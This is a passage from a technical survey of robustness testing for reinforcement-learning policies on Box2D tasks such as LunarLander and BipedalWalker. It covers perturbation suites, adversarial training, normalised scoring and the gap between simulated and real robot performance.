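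| LunarLander, main engine power | 13 | 0 to 50 |
| BipedalWalker, motor torque | 80 | 0 to 200 |
| BipedalWalker, friction | 2.5 | 0 to 10 |
| BipedalWalker, range-finder reach | 5.33 | 0.5 to 20 |

Sideways gravity has much the same effect as a steady wind, which is not on the list. Of the three suites, only CARL has documented settings for the walker's body and motors. Its torque feature weakens all four motors together, so it does not reproduce Song and Schneider's test, in which a single motor failed.

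CARL's bounds don't guarantee that a task is possible. They allow gravity as strong as −20 for the lander, whose main engine has an average thrust of about 1.75 times the craft's weight at the default gravity. With the same engine, the craft's weight exceeds that thrust when gravity is stronger than about −17.5, and even a perfect policy could not brake.

Changing some features also changes other parts of the task. LunarLander's code gives the craft a fixed push for each frame in which an engine fires. Halving the frame rate from 50 to 25 frames per second therefore halves the total push per second, and the main engine can no longer hold the craft up. A researcher who lowered the frame rate to test slower control would also be testing a much weaker engine.

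CARL exposes the side engine's height in LunarLander, which could help repair the task. This height is one of the two mismatched distances that cause the side-engine fault, so raising it from 14 to 17 should remove the mismatch.

In CarRacing, the only feature a user can change is the vehicle, which can be a race car, street car or bus, with different driven wheels and sometimes a trailer. Changing the vehicle alters several physical properties at once, so if an agent fails with the bus, the user cannot tell from that failure whether the bus's weight or length caused it.

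### Landing on other planets

Benjamins and colleagues tested CARL on LunarLander by training DQN policies for light gravity. They drew 100 gravities from a normal distribution centred on Mars's gravity, 3.7 m/s², with a standard deviation of 1.45. They tested each policy for 100 episodes on each of six bodies, with five training seeds. The gravities of the Moon and Mars fall within the central 95% of the training distribution, about 0.9 to 6.5 m/s². Pluto's gravity is below that range, and those of Earth, Neptune and Jupiter are above it.

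During testing, they raised the penalty for a crash from 100 points to 10,000. Each additional percentage point in the crash rate then lowers the average return by about 100 points, so the average mostly measures how often the lander crashes. These returns are not comparable with ordinary LunarLander scores.

The policies failed least often on Pluto, although fewer runs there earned the high returns seen on Mars and the Moon. Benjamins and colleagues suggest that the policies wasted fuel by acting as if the landing would be harder. On Pluto, one frame of full thrust cancels about 28 frames of falling, compared with less than two at LunarLander's default gravity, so a policy that learned to brake on Mars could easily brake too much.

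Crashes became more frequent as gravity increased, though some landings succeeded on Earth and Neptune. Earth's gravity is close to LunarLander's default of −10, so these policies had trouble under nearly standard conditions. Part of the difficulty is that the engine has less thrust to spare in stronger gravity. From the same speed, a full-power stop takes about 1.8 times as much distance on Earth as on Mars, so a policy that brakes at its usual height will hit the ground.

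On Jupiter, however, gravity is about 24.8 m/s² and the engine can support only about 70% of the craft's weight, so a crash there is not evidence about the policy. A second policy trained specifically for Jupiter would have exposed this problem, just as a second walker shows which courses can be finished.

### When knowing the gravity helps

Each policy had two versions, with and without the value of gravity as an extra input. On Mars and the Moon, the versions with this input earned higher returns and crashed less. Benjamins and colleagues plot these results without giving numbers, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

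*Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical reason to expect a benefit from giving the policy the context, such as the strength of gravity. If the best action in some state is to brake under strong gravity and to coast under weak gravity, only a policy that also receives gravity as an input can be optimal under both. The argument doesn't apply if the observation already reveals the context, or if the best action in each state is the same in every context.

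They measure the cost of using one policy for many contexts by the optimality gap,

$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[R(\pi_c^*,c)-R(\pi,c)\right]$$

where $R(\pi,c)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$, and $\pi_c^*$ is the best policy for that context alone. This is the average of the regret that PLR and ACCEL try to estimate. The best policy is normally unknown, so Benjamins and colleagues train a separate specialist for each context and use its return instead.

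On a pole-balancing task with 64 pole lengths, the general policy scored at least 30 points lower than the specialists and finished about 40% fewer episodes. The same experiment would take little compute on LunarLander. At the 95 seconds per DQN run that Becktepe and colleagues measured, one set of 64 specialists would take about 1.7 hours.

Giving a policy the context doesn't always help. In a simulated walker with changing viscosity, policies that received the context learned faster and reached higher returns, but on a pendulum with changing length, average performance was about the same with and without it. Giving the policy every context feature can also make learning harder. In LunarLander, this would enlarge the observation from 8 numbers to 24, and 15 of the 16 added numbers would stay constant in a test that varied only gravity.

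### Disturbances in Robust-Gymnasium

Robust-Gymnasium covers more than 60 tasks, including both variants of LunarLander, BipedalWalker and CarRacing. A disturbance can be random noise or come from an adversary that tries to lower the return. It can act at every step, once per episode or at chosen intervals. For the Box2D tasks, the project page by Gu and colleagues lists disturbances to the observed state, the action and the reward, but none to the dynamics.

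For tasks built on MuJoCo, a 3D physics engine, users can also disturb the dynamics. In one example from Robust Gymnasium's *Robust MuJoCo Tasks*, gravity swings between one and two times its normal value while a four-legged robot is trained. To change LunarLander's gravity, a user would need to use the task's own setting.

One of the adversaries is a large language model. It receives a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and returns a false state for the policy to act on. On LunarLander, disturbing every step of 20 full-length episodes would require 20,000 calls to the model, which defeats the purpose of using a task that needs little compute. Disturbing only occasional steps would require fewer calls. A fair test would also include random errors of the same size, because it is not obvious how a language model could identify the false reading that would do this policy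 the most harm.

Robust-Gymnasium's documentation includes no scores for the Box2D tasks, so the suite is currently useful here for running tests but not as a source of evidence. The documentation also lists action disturbances for the discrete variant of LunarLander, where actions are only labels. Users should check how the suite applies noise to these labels before comparing the discrete and continuous variants.

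### Training against an adversary

Unlike the other two suites, RobustRLlib offers many training methods in a common format. Two of the main ones, RARL and ATLA, train the policy alongside an adversary that also learns.

In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), an adversary pushes on the robot with a limited force. Training alternates between teaching the policy to earn a high return despite the pushes and teaching the adversary to lower that return. In *RRLS*, a suite of MuJoCo tasks, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) describe this as a game with opposing goals. The adversary can choose a new push at every step, whereas in the basic robust objective it picks one set of physics before the episode begins. They also warn that training can settle at a point where neither side improves, even though the policy does not solve the robust problem.

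If the adversary is too strong, the policy may never learn the task. In CarRacing, where the adversary pushes the car's body, Chen and colleagues gave the driver a head start of 40,000 training steps when it used PPO and 300,000 when it used TRPO, an older relative of PPO. They also gave the driver two or five blocks of training for each block the adversary received. A one-legged hopping robot needed neither the head start nor the extra blocks. Song and Schneider's walkers failed 91% of the time after training against a pushing adversary, which shows why such settings matter.

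ATLA, short for alternating training with learned adversaries, uses an adversary that falsifies observations instead. The adversary learns to lower the return of the whole episode, whereas the gradient attacks in RoAd-RL try to change the current action. ATLA's adversary can therefore cause an error that is harmless at first but leads to a crash later. In CarRacing, it could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255. A variant called ATLA-SA also penalises the policy for reacting strongly to small changes in its observation. ATLA-SA includes a memory of 100 steps on most tasks, but not on CarRacing.

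### Learning from recordings

RobustRLlib divides its training methods into three tracks: online, offline and safe. The main test uses only the online and offline tracks. Online methods, such as PPO, SAC, RARL and the original ATLA, train in the simulator. Offline methods learn from a fixed set of recorded flights or movements and can't try anything new during training. This is useful when practice is dangerous or expensive, but a network may overestimate the value of an action that never appears in the recordings, and the error can't be corrected by trying the action. Many offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

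Robustness is harder to learn this way, because flights recorded in still air contain no strong wind. RFQI, an offline method, assumes that the next state may be somewhat worse than the recorded one and trains for the worst case. RORL trains the policy and its value estimates to change little when the observation changes slightly. Other methods learn their own simulator from the recordings. PLR-PVL trains three such simulators and learns from whichever predicted future has the highest positive value loss, the same score that PLR uses to choose courses for a walker.

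LunarLander appears only in the offline track and CarRacing only in the online track. RobustRLlib therefore has no result for RARL or domain randomisation on LunarLander, and none for offline methods on CarRacing. BipedalWalker does not appear at all. (The task called Walker2d is a different two-legged robot, simulated in MuJoCo.)

### What RobustRLlib changes in the two tasks

The main test includes 20 algorithms, 6 standard and 14 robust, and 220 perturbation settings. The 8 online and 12 offline algorithms form separate tracks, each with its own 110 settings. Chen and colleagues trained every algorithm with five seeds, froze the policies, and ran 20 episodes per setting. They grouped the settings into four levels, from the mildest (Q1) to the most severe (Q4). Each Box2D task has 18 settings. All setting values except wind are multiples of the normal value.

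| Task and factor | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, gravity | 0.9, 1.1 | 1.15 | 0.85 | 0.75, 1.25 |
| LunarLander, engine power | 0.9, 1.1 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.6, 1.4 |
| LunarLander, wind | 5, 10 | 15 | 20 | 25, 30 |
| CarRacing, vehicle shape | 0.8, 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6, 1.8 |
| CarRacing, actuator strength | 0.8, 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.4, 1.6 |
| CarRacing, road friction | 0.9, 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6, 0.7 |

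Settings at the same level can differ greatly in difficulty. With gravity at 1.25 times normal, the main engine's maximum thrust is still 1.4 times the lander's weight. With engine power at 0.6 times normal instead, the ratio is only about 1.05, assuming that the setting scales the main engine, so a policy has to start braking almost immediately. A wind setting of 30 is also severe, because the lander would have to tilt by about 30 degrees to hold its position in the strongest gusts, which is more than the built-in pilot ever aims for.

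Gravity at 0.85 times normal is just weak enough that even the lowest throttle holds the craft up, while at 1.15 times normal the policy can descend by throttling down. This is some reason to place 0.85 at a higher level.

Gravity at 1.25 times normal is −12.5, outside the range LunarLander accepts. Chen and colleagues describe only a general operation that multiplies a named parameter of the simulation. If this operation passed −12.5 through the usual gravity setting, the built-in check should reject it. If it instead changed the stored value after creating the task, version 3 would build its next world with the new gravity and could bypass the check.

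A user can confirm which gravity is active by letting the craft fall with its engines off. The vertical speed reading should change by about 0.033 per frame at a gravity of −12.5, compared with 0.027 at the default. Without this check, if the gravity change silently failed, every policy would look robust to it.

### The normalised score

Returns on different tasks have different scales, so Chen and colleagues convert an average return $R$ to

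$$S=100\,\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

For LunarLander, $R_{\min}$ is −213.9, the return of a random policy. $R_{\max}$ is 136.9, the return on the nominal task of a policy trained with IQL, a standard offline method. A return of 200 therefore scores

$$100\times\frac{200+213.9}{136.9+213.9}\approx 118$$

A score of 100 on LunarLander is well below the solved threshold. The IQL policies learned from about a million steps of data collected by partly trained SAC policies, and they don't land reliably even in the unmodified environment. Low nominal performance also made PPO's results in RoAd-RL hard to interpret.

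Because $R_{\min}$ is low, poor landings can still score fairly well. A policy that descends neatly to the pad and then crashes might earn about 120 points for the descent, then lose 100 for the crash and 20 for fuel. Its return would be 0, which converts to a score of 61.

CarRacing's anchors are −30.44, again from a random policy, and 900, the solved threshold. A return of 500 gives a normalised score of 57. A 10-point advantage in normalised score equals 35 points of return in LunarLander but 93 in CarRacing. Chen and colleagues average the scores within each task before averaging across tasks, so a task with many settings does not count more than the others.

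### How much robust training gains

Averaged over the tasks, the robust methods scored higher than the standard ones at every level, but their advantage shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe, where a user would want it most. Scores fell for both groups as the changes grew.

This advantage may partly reflect which algorithms are in each group. Six of the 14 robust methods are online, compared with two of the six standard ones, and the two tracks share only some of their tasks. Chen and colleagues also compare robust methods with the standard algorithm each one builds on, which reduces this problem. The table gives both comparisons, with 95% intervals in brackets.

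| Type of robust method | Gain over own base algorithm | Gain over all standard algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the learning | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 (7.2 to 11.8) |
| Online, changes the environment | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 (7.3 to 11.8) |
| Offline, changes the learning | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 (1.3 to 4.4) |
| Offline, changes the data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 (4.2 to 11.1) |
| Offline, generates possible futures | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 (7.9 to 11.7) |

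The last two rows show how much the comparison matters. Both types look 8 to 10 points better than standard training, yet neither clearly beats its own base algorithm. (Only methods with a matching base algorithm count in the first column, which leaves a single method in two of the offline rows.)

The online gains are clearer, but some of the gain could come from longer training. Two of the three methods in the first row, ATLA and ATLA-SA, trained for about five million steps, while plain PPO trained for two million. Chen and colleagues followed ATLA's published settings, and the original ATLA study made the same comparison. Training a PPO policy for five million steps would take little compute and show whether longer training explains any of the gain.

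Domain randomisation had a different advantage. On the three locomotion tasks, its policies trained with variations in gravity, body shape and actuator strength, the same three quantities that the main test changes. These variations were at most 10%, which matches the test's mildest level but not its larger changes.

### Stated targets and actual strengths

Most robust methods target one kind of change, but the target doesn't fully predict where a method does best. Chen and colleagues tested this on the hopping robot, with 22 disturbances in each track. Domain randomisation and ATLA-SA each performed best on the changes they target, but domain randomisation also performed best when actions were delayed, and ATLA-SA when actions were altered. The best offline method depended on the kind of disturbance.

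This may be because some disturbances have similar effects. A late action and a changed body both make the robot respond differently than usual to the policy's actions, so training with one may help with the other. The experiment doesn't test this, and the ranking might differ for a lander or a car.

The main test also compares on-policy methods, which learn only from recent experience, with off-policy methods, which also reuse older experience. Off-policy methods, such as SAC, generally scored higher on the locomotion tasks, while on-policy methods, such as PPO, did better on CarRacing and one of the mazes. Chen and colleagues plot the scores for each task but don't list them, so the size of the on-policy methods' lead on CarRacing is uncertain.

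They suggest that recent practice may be more useful when a policy has to learn to see and steer at the same time. Training length could also explain the difference, since the SAC-based methods trained for one million steps and the PPO-based ones for two to five million. PPO usually needs more steps, and on Walker2d two million PPO steps took only half as long as one million SAC steps. But the result still compares particular training budgets, so it doesn't show that off-policy learning is inherently worse at driving from images.

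### A humanoid, a drawer and a battery

Chen and colleagues also tested larger robots in simulation. They used five PPO-based methods to train a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk and a Franka robot arm to open a drawer, with three training seeds each. Two of the methods, RAMU and SPiDR, belong to the safe track. They limit unsafe behavior, such as pushing a joint too close to the end of its range, while accounting for uncertain physics.

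When their actions arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late, the two highest-scoring humanoid policies stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes. On the drawer task, ordinary domain randomisation and SPiDR both had a success rate of 99.6%, but none of the domain randomisation episodes stayed within the limit on joint costs, compared with 84% of SPiDR's.

The last test used π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Chen and colleagues trained it further on demonstrations of two robot arms inserting a battery into a computer mouse, then varied eight conditions in a simulator. The model kept 95% of its normal score at the largest change in gravity but only 33% at the strongest image blur. The blur altered the images by 13%, while a change in brightness altered them about seven times as much and had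 almost no effect on the score. The size of a change in pixel values therefore predicts its effect poorly, which is also a reason for caution about attacks on CarRacing that limit only the change per pixel.

The score measures how closely the simulated arms follow a recorded demonstration. A run could therefore score 95% without inserting the battery, because a small error at the last moment could make it miss the slot.

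Chen and colleagues had measurements from the physical robot for two of the eight conditions. The logged delay between a command and its execution was 83 milliseconds, and the logged error in the commands was 0.020 radians, about 1.1 degrees. Both are at the second of the four levels, so the simulator tests also cover harsher conditions than those logged. The logged delay, about four frames in LunarLander, would be a realistic starting point for a test on that task.

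## From the 2D tasks to physical machines

A measured delay is easy to add to LunarLander, but most differences between a simulator and a machine are harder to reproduce. The differences that make a policy do worse on the machine are known as the sim-to-real gap, and they exist even for detailed 3D simulators of a particular robot. In *SHOES* (2026), a policy from simulation drove a real legged robot backwards at only half the commanded speed. The gap is wider for the Box2D tasks, which leave out the third dimension, sensor noise and delay, most of the behaviour of real motors, flexible parts, wear, and the cost of a fall. (CarRacing has the further problem that its recoloured images look little like what a camera sees outdoors.)

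### Falling sideways

A rigid body in space can move along three axes and rotate about all three, but in a plane it can move along only two and rotate about one. The robot in BipedalWalker is confined to a plane, so it can pitch forwards or backwards but can't topple sideways, drift off its course or turn.

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) tested a real humanoid robot whose hardware had been altered to differ from the simulator. After training with ordinary domain randomisation, the robot fell on rough ground with every training seed. After training with random forces, it crossed the ground with some seeds but failed or turned badly off course with others. The paper's own method, which disturbs the joint torques during training, succeeded with every seed. The 2D BipedalWalker task could reproduce some of the falls but none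 of the turning.

### Noisy and late readings

The Mini Pupper 2 is a four-legged robot that costs $300 and uses $8 motors. Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware*, measured a delay of 76 milliseconds between a command and the motor's response, which is nearly four steps of BipedalWalker. Typical research robots use motors that cost $200 to $500 each and respond in under 5 milliseconds.

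The cheap motors also report only their position, with a typical error of 0.101 radians, or about 6 degrees. A program has to estimate speed from the difference between two readings 0.04 seconds apart, which magnifies the error. If the errors in the two readings are independent, the speed error should be

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\times 0.101}{0.04}\approx 3.6\ \text{radians per second}$$

This is close to the measured 3.17. BipedalWalker gives the policy exact joint speeds.

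To test whether such readings were useful, Weddington and colleagues then added increasing noise to the joint readings in simulation and compared the resulting gait with the gait when all the readings were set to zero. Above a noise level of about 0.2, the policy walked better with the readings set to zero. The measured position error was below this limit and the speed error was far above it, so they ran the robot without its speed readings. The limit is only a rough guide because they added the same amount of noise to angles and speeds, which have different units.

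More expensive robots have shorter delays. *Booster Gym* (2025) reports 9 to 12 milliseconds for a humanoid, less than one step of BipedalWalker. But even a short delay can change which policy is better. In *LoComposition* (2026), Kordos, Franz and colleagues trained policies for the four-legged Unitree Go2 with and without a penalty for using energy. In simulation, the policies trained without the penalty mastered harder terrain, reaching an average level of 3.72 compared with 3.11. On two real obstacle courses, however, they succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, compared with 9 of 10 for the policies trained with the penalty.

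Kordos and colleagues suggest that timing explains the reversal. Without the penalty, the robot bounded and spent about a quarter of its time in the air, where a late command is hard to correct. Adding a delay of one step (20 milliseconds) to the simulator raised the error in its speed from 0.17 to 0.47 metres per second, compared with a rise from 0.19 to 0.26 with the penalty. Ordinary simulated scores had not shown this weakness. The same test would be easy to run on BipedalWalker, although Kordos and colleagues used it to explain a hardware result they already had.

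### What a real motor does

A Box2D motor applies its torque without delay. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, describe a real joint more fully. Leaving out corrections by the motor's own software, their model is

$$I\ddot q+d\dot q=\mathrm{sat}\big(P(\hat q-q+b)-D\dot q\big)+\tau_f$$

Here $q$ is the joint's angle, $\hat q$ is the commanded angle, and the dots stand for rates of change. $I$ is the joint's inertia, $d$ its damping, $\tau_f$ its friction, and $b$ a constant error in its angle reading. $P$ and $D$ are known settings of the motor controller, and "sat" limits the torque to what the motor can deliver.

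They fitted these four unknowns for each joint of a 12-joint robot, plus one overall delay, for a total of 49 numbers. The data came from about 20 seconds of the robot swinging its legs in the air. They then trained policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot that weighs 53 kilograms. A policy trained in a simulator without a motor model lost control after about 3 seconds of forward walking, and a crane had to catch the robot. With the fitted model, ANYmal walked at about 0.85 metres per second when commanded to walk at 1 metre per second.

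Even the fitted simulator overestimated ANYmal's running speed. The robot reached about 4 metres per second in simulation but only 3 in reality, because its battery could not supply enough current.

Other robots give similar results. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues, 2026) compared a policy trained with a default motor model to one trained with a model fitted to recorded movements. Over 10 runs on a real robot, the fitted model increased the average distance by 46% and reduced unwanted turning by 75%. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), the two-legged robot Bolt collapsed immediately if training had not accounted for joint friction.

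These motor errors last a whole episode, so a fixed change in friction or motor strength simulates them better than noise that is resampled every frame.

A policy may also learn movements that would damage a real motor. Kordos and colleagues trained one policy without limits on torque, speed and posture, and it learned to exploit inaccuracies in the simulator. It exceeded its most frequently broken limit in 53% of steps, compared with 0.5% for the policy trained with limits.

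### Flexible parts, wear and heat

Box2D's bodies never bend, and its joints have no gear slack. In *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025), policies trained without slack and flexibility in the joints were brittle on the real humanoid. How much this omission matters seems to depend on the robot. ANYmal has springs in its drives, yet it walked 4.1 kilometres on one battery charge using a policy that Bjelonic and colleagues trained with a rigid model.

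Wear changes a robot over months. According to *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026), worn gears and bearings add friction, slack and flexibility to some joints more than others. A weak motor or extra friction in BipedalWalker can imitate part of this, but not the slack, which lets a motor turn slightly before the leg moves.

*Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) compares two policies on Cassie, a two-legged robot, with severe degradation in many joints. The standard policy had an average return of 3.9, while the policy that accounted for joint health had 40.5. The researchers chose these degradation levels, so the figures don't show how quickly a real Cassie would wear out. For ANYmal, Bjelonic and colleagues expect wear to cause only small errors when parameters fitted to one robot are used on another.

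Heat can stop a robot long before its battery runs out. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, had a Go2 robot carry 5 kilograms at 1 metre per second. With an ordinary learned policy, a motor overheated and the robot shut down after 19 minutes. A policy that limited heat kept the robot walking for 174 minutes, until the battery ran out. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026), a robot with a 3-kilogram load overheated after 7 minutes with the standard policy but walked for more than 26 minutes with a heat-aware one.

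A BipedalWalker episode lasts at most 32 seconds, which is too short for overheating to appear. In Ségas and colleagues' model, an extra 10 watts of heat in a motor raises its temperature by half a degree in 20 seconds, but eventually by about 20 degrees. They solved this problem by calculating the temperature each motor would eventually reach if the current gait continued, and penalising mainly the hottest motors.

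BipedalWalker's torque penalty is a poor proxy for motor heating. A motor's heat grows with the square of its torque, so one motor applying 20 units of torque produces twice as much heat as two identical motors applying 10 each. The penalty is the same in both cases because it depends only on total torque.

### The cost of a fall

BipedalWalker deducts 100 points for a fall and starts the next episode with an undamaged robot. Suppose one walker finishes 98% of courses with 310 points and falls halfway through the rest, scoring about 50 points on each. Its average return is about 305. Another walker never falls but moves less efficiently, and scores 300 every time. The first walker has the higher average return, but if a course takes 30 seconds, it falls about once every 25 minutes.

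On a real humanoid, this could be unacceptable. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that one broken knee or wrist puts the whole robot out of use until someone repairs it. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) reports that when the G1 humanoid went limp during a fall in tests, the impacts exceeded 400 newtons.

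How a robot falls matters too. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a policy that takes over when a fall is unavoidable. The policy reduced the peak contact force by 68% and prevented 99% of collisions with vulnerable parts. BipedalWalker can't measure this benefit because the episode ends as soon as the hull touches the ground.

### One method on LunarLander and on a robot arm

*Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) tested the same training method on LunarLander and on a physical robot. The method is meant to improve on ordinary domain randomisation, which spends as much training time on easy settings as on hard ones. It trains a second network to distinguish flights under changed physics from flights under the default physics. If the network can do this easily, the policy is behaving differently under the changed physics, and the method selects such settings more often.

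"Active Domain Randomization" varied the main engine's strength in LunarLander between 8 and 20, with 13 as the default. Every method solved the task at strengths above 12. Between 8 and 11, active randomisation did much better than ordinary randomisation and nearly matched a policy trained only on those weak engines.

The robot was a small Poppy Ergo Jr. arm, which had to reach a target or push a puck. Mehta and colleagues trained its policies in separate simulations of the arm, so the experiment tested whether the method transferred, not whether a LunarLander policy did. They then changed the real arm's motor torque or the puck's friction. For each setting, they tested five policies per method, each on 25 goals. Active randomisation did "better or similar" overall, and its results varied less.

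The gain on the arm was smaller and less consistent than on LunarLander, though in the same direction. LunarLander suited the method well because only one quantity varied, the difficult settings were all at one end of its range, and the test settings lay inside the training range. The real arm also differed from its simulator in ways that training did not cover. Mehta and colleagues did not test a policy without randomisation on the arm, so the comparison can't show how much either form helped there.

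The first attempt on LunarLander failed because the range of engine strengths went down to 6, which is too weak for landing. The method concentrated on the weakest engines and produced poor policies. At the default strength of 13, the engine's average thrust is about 1.75 times the craft's weight, so at a strength of about 7.4 it only equals the weight. Below that, no policy can brake. Raising the lower limit to 8 solved the problem, which a calculation by hand would have revealed.

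Researchers still use these simulations. *Fast and Robust* (2025), for example, uses LunarLander and the same two simulated arm tasks to test a newer way of choosing training settings.

### A 3D lander with an adversary

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado and colleagues, 2026) uses a more realistic version of the landing problem. Its lander is a single point that moves in three dimensions, cannot tilt, and gets lighter as it burns fuel. It has three degrees of freedom, the same number as LunarLander's craft, which moves horizontally and vertically and can tilt.

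They trained a PPO policy in three stages, first without disturbances, then with random ones, and finally against an adversary that was also trained with PPO. The adversary controlled three disturbances:

- an outside force on the craft, with a variable size and direction
- an error in the direction of the thrust
- a loss of engine efficiency, so that the engine needs more fuel for the same thrust

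It could change each disturbance only gradually and within the limits used in the random training. Its reward was the craft's final distance from the pad.

The adversary stayed within the same limits as the random disturbances, but it significantly worsened the landings of the policy trained on them. Random testing had therefore overestimated that policy's robustness. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues then tested all three policies on disturbances inside and beyond the training range, applied separately and together, with 100 flights per scenario. The policy trained without disturbances performed worse under any disturbance. Random training helped in most conditions. Adversarial training helped more under strong disturbances but reduced precision somewhat under weak ones.

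Leiva-Vélez and colleagues call the results preliminary and suggest mixing calm, random and adversarial conditions throughout training to avoid that loss. They also plan to add rotation. They do not report repeating the training, so another run might produce a different result.

The policy's observation includes all three disturbances, which makes the task easier than a real landing. The policy receives the thrust error directly and can correct for it, but a real craft would have to estimate this error from its motion. Testing the policy without these inputs would show how much it depends on them.

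LunarLander is harder than this 3D task in one respect. Its craft must tilt before the main engine can push it sideways, whereas the 3D lander can thrust in any direction immediately. A third dimension therefore does not by itself make a task a better model of a spacecraft.

### Simulated scores and real pendulums

The "AI Olympics with RealAIGym" competition tests controllers in simulation and on a real two-link pendulum. The controller has to swing the pendulum upright and keep it there with one motor, which is at the elbow in the acrobot version and at the shoulder in the pendubot version. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 2024 final, in which all four teams used reinforcement learning.

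A run's performance score is 0 if the swing-up fails. Otherwise it is 1 minus the average of five penalties, for time, energy, torque, jerky torque and speed, each between 0 and 1. The robustness score is the average success rate in simulation under six kinds of perturbation, including noise, delay, a sluggish motor and errors in the physical model. Each controller had ten trials on hardware with unexpected pushes.

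| Version | Entrant | Simulated performance | Simulated robustness | Hardware performance | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | MC-PILCO | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 10 |
| Acrobot | AR-EAPO | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 8 |
| Acrobot | HistorySAC | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Acrobot | EvolSAC | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Pendubot | AR-EAPO | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 10 |
| Pendubot | MC-PILCO | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 10 |
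| Pendubot | HistorySAC | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 7 |
| Pendubot | EvolSAC | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 2 |

The controllers ranked differently in simulation and on hardware for both the acrobot and the pendubot. MC-PILCO ranked last on every simulated score, but on hardware it came first on the acrobot and a very close second on the pendubot. HistorySAC had the best simulated performance on both systems and came third on hardware.

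The hardware trials did not test the same frozen policies as the simulation round, though. MC-PILCO learns a model of the machine from recorded data, and for the hardware round its team trained it on data from the real pendulum, so the policy could account for effects that the simulator lacked. EvolSAC's low scores may have come from its final training stage, which optimised the competition's simulated score directly and may have fitted the policy too closely to the simulator. They may also have come from a lack of on-site tuning, as its team could not attend the final.

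The competition therefore shows that a method's ability to use a little real data can matter more than its score in simulation. It gives weaker evidence about whether a simulated robustness score predicts how the same policy will do on hardware. AR-EAPO had high robustness scores on both versions and did well on both real pendulums. HistorySAC scored slightly higher for robustness on the acrobot but succeeded only once. Testing each simulation-trained policy on the real pendulum before any tuning would answer the question directly.

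The fourth competition, in 2026, skips the simulation round. Teams develop their controllers on remote hardware without knowing its physical parameters. *Real-Time Nonlinear MPC via Sequential Quadratic Programming with Structure-Exploiting ADMM* (Karydakis and Chatzilygeroudis, 2026) describes an entry that plans each movement from a physical model instead of using reinforcement learning. The controller succeeded in all ten undisturbed acrobot trials and seven of ten disturbed ones, but it needed a small torque at the passive joint to compensate for friction.

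### Is a failure more informative than a success?

A common argument is that a real machine is harder than a toy task in every way, so a method that fails on the toy task will also fail on the machine, but success on the toy task doesn't guarantee success on the machine. On this view, researchers learn much only from failures on the toy task.

The argument depends on how often a good method fails the toy test. Let $s$ be the chance that a method which would work on the machine passes the test, and $f$ the chance that a method which wouldn't work passes it anyway. If the two kinds of method are equally common, then

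$$P(\text{works}\mid\text{passed})=\frac{s}{s+f},\qquad P(\text{works}\mid\text{failed})=\frac{1-s}{(1-s)+(1-f)}$$

If $s$ is 0.95 and $f$ is 0.7, a pass raises the chance that the method works from 50% to 58%, while a failure lowers it to 14%, so a failure is much more informative. If poor tuning makes both kinds of method fail more often, so that $s$ is 0.7 and $f$ is 0.5, a pass still raises the chance to 58%, but a failure lowers it only to 38% and so loses most of its advantage over a pass.

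Many failures in experiments on these tasks reveal little about the method. LunarLander's engine can be too weak to brake, a course can be impossible to cross, and an adversary can be so strong that the policy never learns to walk. A LunarLander policy also receives no information about wind or gravity, whereas a real spacecraft can measure its acceleration, so a policy might fail on the toy task because it lacks a reading that the machine would provide. MC-PILCO's results also count against the argument, since the method with the worst simulated scores was among the best on hardware.

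A method's LunarLander policies might crash at a wind power of 5. The strongest gusts push with less than half the force of a side engine, so the craft has enough thrust to resist them. The researcher can next check whether the policies land reliably without wind. If they don't, the method may only need better settings or longer training. If they do, the researcher can train another policy in the same wind. If that policy lands, the task is possible and the crashes are a real weakness of the original policies. Repeating the test in a separately written simulator would help rule out a fault in LunarLander's code.

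A success is also stronger evidence if the test includes a difference known to matter on hardware. ANYmal's policy without a motor model had learned to walk in its own simulator, but that was almost no guide to how it would perform on the robot. In Kordos and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the policy that tolerated a 20-millisecond delay also did better on the real Go2. Passing such a test is still weak evidence, but better than a high return on the nominal task.

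### Which claims need hardware

A Box2D result can support some claims by itself and only suggest others:

| Claim | Is a Box2D result enough? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A training mechanism works | Yes, on the tested task | The same method with and without the mechanism, over many seeds |
| A method is fragile | Yes, under the tested change | Good nominal performance and proof that another policy can cope |
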